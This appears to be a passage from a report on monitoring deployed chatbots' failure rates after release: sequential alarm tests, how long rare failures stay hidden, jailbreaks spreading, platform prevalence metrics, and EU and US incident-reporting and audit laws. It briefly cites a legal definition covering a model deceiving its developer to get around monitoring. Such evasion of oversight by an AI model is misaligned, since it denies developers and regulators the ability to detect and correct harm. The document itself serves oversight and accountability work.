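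Sequential tests provide such alarms. A simple one starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each day by

(chance of today's count at the bad rate) / (chance of today's count at the permitted rate).

If the permitted average is one bad conversation a day and the bad average is ten, a day with k bad conversations multiplies the score by 10^k × e^(−9). A day with one bad conversation shrinks the score to about a thousandth of its value, and a day with ten multiplies it by about 1.2 million. As long as the true rate stays within the limit, the expected score never exceeds 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, even if the developer checks it every day for decades.

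After a year of ordinary days, though, the score would be so close to zero that it might take months to climb back up after a real rise began. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a weaker one. With the alarm set at 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 days.

Seven bad conversations in one day are enough to set off this alarm. If the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the expected count rises from one a day to ten, and the alarm has an 87% chance of going off on the first day and a 99% chance of going off by the second. Smaller increases take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method whose expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase in harm. In the chatbot example, even a test designed to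 catch a doubling of the rate would need about two and a half weeks to detect it.

An alarm should also ignore harmless changes. During a World Cup, people ask a chatbot more about football, and a test for any change in traffic would raise an alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents sequential tests that respond only when the model's average error, or some other measure of risk, rises significantly.

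Updates to the model are harder to handle. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* points out that a threshold calibrated for one model certifies nothing about its replacement, and that earlier sequential risk monitors were valid only while the model stayed fixed. It presents a monitor for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. This monitor covers the whole series of models by dividing the permitted false-alarm probability between errors in threshold calibration and errors in monitoring.

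### How long a rare failure stays hidden

The same sample reveals much less about rare failures. Each row below shows a tenfold rise in the failure rate.

| Rise in the failure rate | Bad conversations in the sample after the rise | Time until ten are expected | Bad conversations among all users by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 a day | 1 day | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 every 10 days | 100 days | 100,000 |
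| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 every 100 days | 2.7 years | 100,000 |

In the last row, the developer has a 37% chance of seeing no bad conversation in the first 100 days. Seeing one would not prove that the rate had risen, because even before the rise there was about a 10% chance of a case in any 100 days.

The last column is the same in every row because the developer always grades one conversation in 10,000. Whether monitoring can enforce a limit therefore depends on how many failures the developer can tolerate before anyone notices. A developer might accept 100,000 rude replies, but not 100,000 conversations that give working help with a poisoning. For help with a mass-casualty weapon, even one failure may be too many, so compliance has to rest on pre-release evidence and on safeguards that block individual attempts.

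A developer can improve these odds by sampling suspicious conversations more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that does this to estimate daily how often people on a platform see prohibited content. In the chatbot example, a rate of one in ten million means 100 bad conversations a day. Suppose a classifier places 90 of them in the riskiest 1% of traffic, and the developer draws half of the sample from that 1%. The developer would then find a bad conversation about every two days instead of every 100.

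The ten that the classifier missed are spread over the other 990 million conversations, where the developer would find one about every five and a half years. The estimate could therefore also leave out a new jailbreak that the classifier doesn't detect.

### Why the rate moves when the model does not

The overall failure rate can change even if the model and its safeguards stay the same, because it weights each kind of use by its share of traffic. If one conversation in ten million uses a jailbreak that works half the time, the jailbreak adds one in 20 million to the failure rate. If someone posts it online and its share of traffic rises to one in 10,000, it adds one in 20,000. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation of such a leak, the developer had about two months to notice. An evenly drawn sample needs longer than that, 100 days, to produce one expected case at a rate of one in ten million.

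Attackers also move between companies. Suppose 1,000 people a day try to get harmful help from one chatbot and 1% succeed, while 9,000 try a rival with weaker safeguards. If the rival improves its safeguards and half of its attackers switch, the first chatbot will have 5,500 attackers and 55 successes a day instead of 10. When attackers leave for a weaker system, the developer's failure rate falls without making the public safer.

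New tools change the harm a failure can cause. If a chatbot that can only write text confuses two people with the same name, the user may notice the mistake. Once the chatbot can send email, the same mistake may send a medical record to a stranger.

To find out why the rate rose, a developer can run a fixed set of old conversations through the current system every week, much as OpenAI replayed conversations to separate the effects of changed traffic from those of a poor simulation. If the rate on the fixed set is steady while the live rate climbs, usage has changed. Knowing this helps the developer choose a remedy, but it should not excuse a breach, because a popular jailbreak harms people even when the model is unchanged.

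### Harm outside the logs

A log ends with the conversation, so monitoring can measure how often a model gives instructions for a poisoning, but not how many people die from them. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email written by a chatbot may never have used one. A programmer may accept code with a security hole that nobody exploits for a year. If one user posts dangerous instructions online, thousands may read them, though the log contains only one reply.

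Developers have no logs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A user can remove the refusal training, and the developer can neither ban that user nor recall the copy. The developer also does not know how many conversations take place, so it cannot calculate a failure rate. If a company offers the same model on its website, the failure rate there is a poor guide to the rate for downloaded copies. Attackers who are refused on the website may download the model instead, which makes the website's rate look better.

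Reports from users, hospitals and the police can reveal some of this harm. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a platform's estimated rates for different kinds of prohibited content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so neither source can replace the other.

### What YouTube and Meta publish

Online platforms have published population-level rates for years. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the estimated percentage of views in a quarter that go to videos that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam. YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and adds up their decisions. Meta similarly measures prevalence by sampling content views on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook (2019) explained that it counts views because content does harm by being seen, and some posts may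 be seen far more than others.

These rates are far higher than the ones that matter most for AI misuse. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) put hate speech at about five in every 10,000 views. A random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 50 views of hate speech, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 14%. Estimating a rate of one in ten million with the same precision would take 500 million views.

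Both companies have had outside reviews, which mostly examined methods and procedures. Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). According to Analysis Group, a consultancy affiliated with Barnett, he read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists and analysed illustrative summary data before calling the method "thoroughly sensible". An academic group that reviewed Facebook's metrics also found them reasonable. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), the group considered the company's checks on its reviewers well designed "if executed as described" and asked for more transparency.

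The accounting firm EY assessed Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them "fairly stated, in all material respects", according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). Meta says the assessment's scope included controls over how it collects, moves, aggregates and reports its data. This is good evidence that the published numbers follow from Meta's own criteria, but not that the criteria are right.

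The Verge's 2021 article on YouTube's violative view rate made a similar criticism, that the rate depends on what YouTube thinks it should remove and that the company allows some obviously troubling videos. A change in the rules can also change the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that a stricter gambling policy slightly raised the rate in 2025. In a quarterly report quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta attributed increases in the measured prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and bullying largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows.

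### Monitoring and incident reports under the law

In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to keep monitoring their most advanced models after release. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* also tells them to record relevant information before anything goes wrong, because by the time they learn of a serious incident the evidence may be scattered or overwritten. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code sets deadlines for reports, including for serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, but the law firm Latham & Watkins says the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear.

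A July 2026 amendment postponed some of the EU's AI rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the main delay, to December 2027 or later, applies to high-risk AI systems. The duties on general-purpose models are in a different chapter of the AI Act and still apply.

In the United States, several states require reports of individual disasters. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring outside a test, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

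These definitions would miss many breaches of a statistical limit. If a chatbot gave effective help with poisonings a hundred times as often as before, and this led to 60 separate murders, no single event would reach California's threshold of 50 victims. The developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody would have lost control of the model or been deceived by it.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred. The state opened its registration portal for large developers in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois enacted a law with the same deadline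 in July 2026.

In California and New York, members of the public can also report incidents, which may reveal cases missing from the developer's logs. But both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Outsiders will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. None of the three state laws requires a developer to state a failure rate.

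### Whether outsiders can check a stated rate

The public cannot check a failure rate that a chatbot developer announces, because chatbot conversations are private and only the developer has all of them. On YouTube, by contrast, researchers can watch a sample of videos and judge them. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that publishes a false rate therefore takes a legal risk there, but someone would still have to discover that the rate was false.

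Regulators have more power. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models since August 2026. California relies more on what companies disclose, and its bill set no particular standards for those disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An earlier draft included yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to an Assembly analysis of that draft, but the final law does not require them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting California's law into practice, concludes that the state needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

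Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that an auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, set the first audits for 2028, gave auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, and barred developers from tying payment to the result. Developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. The law does not require a framework to include a maximum failure rate, but if one did, the auditor would have grounds to check it.

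To test a stated rate, an auditor would need to sample from the complete logs, since a developer could otherwise leave out the worst traffic. Suppose the developer claims a rate of one bad conversation in 100,000, and the auditor rejects the claim if a sample of 50,000 contains three or more. If the claim is true, the auditor has a 1.4% chance of rejecting it. If the real rate is ten times higher, the chance of rejection is 88%. At a minute per conversation, one person would need about half a year to read the sample. The same check on a claim of one in ten million would require reading five million conversations, a year's work for about 50 people.
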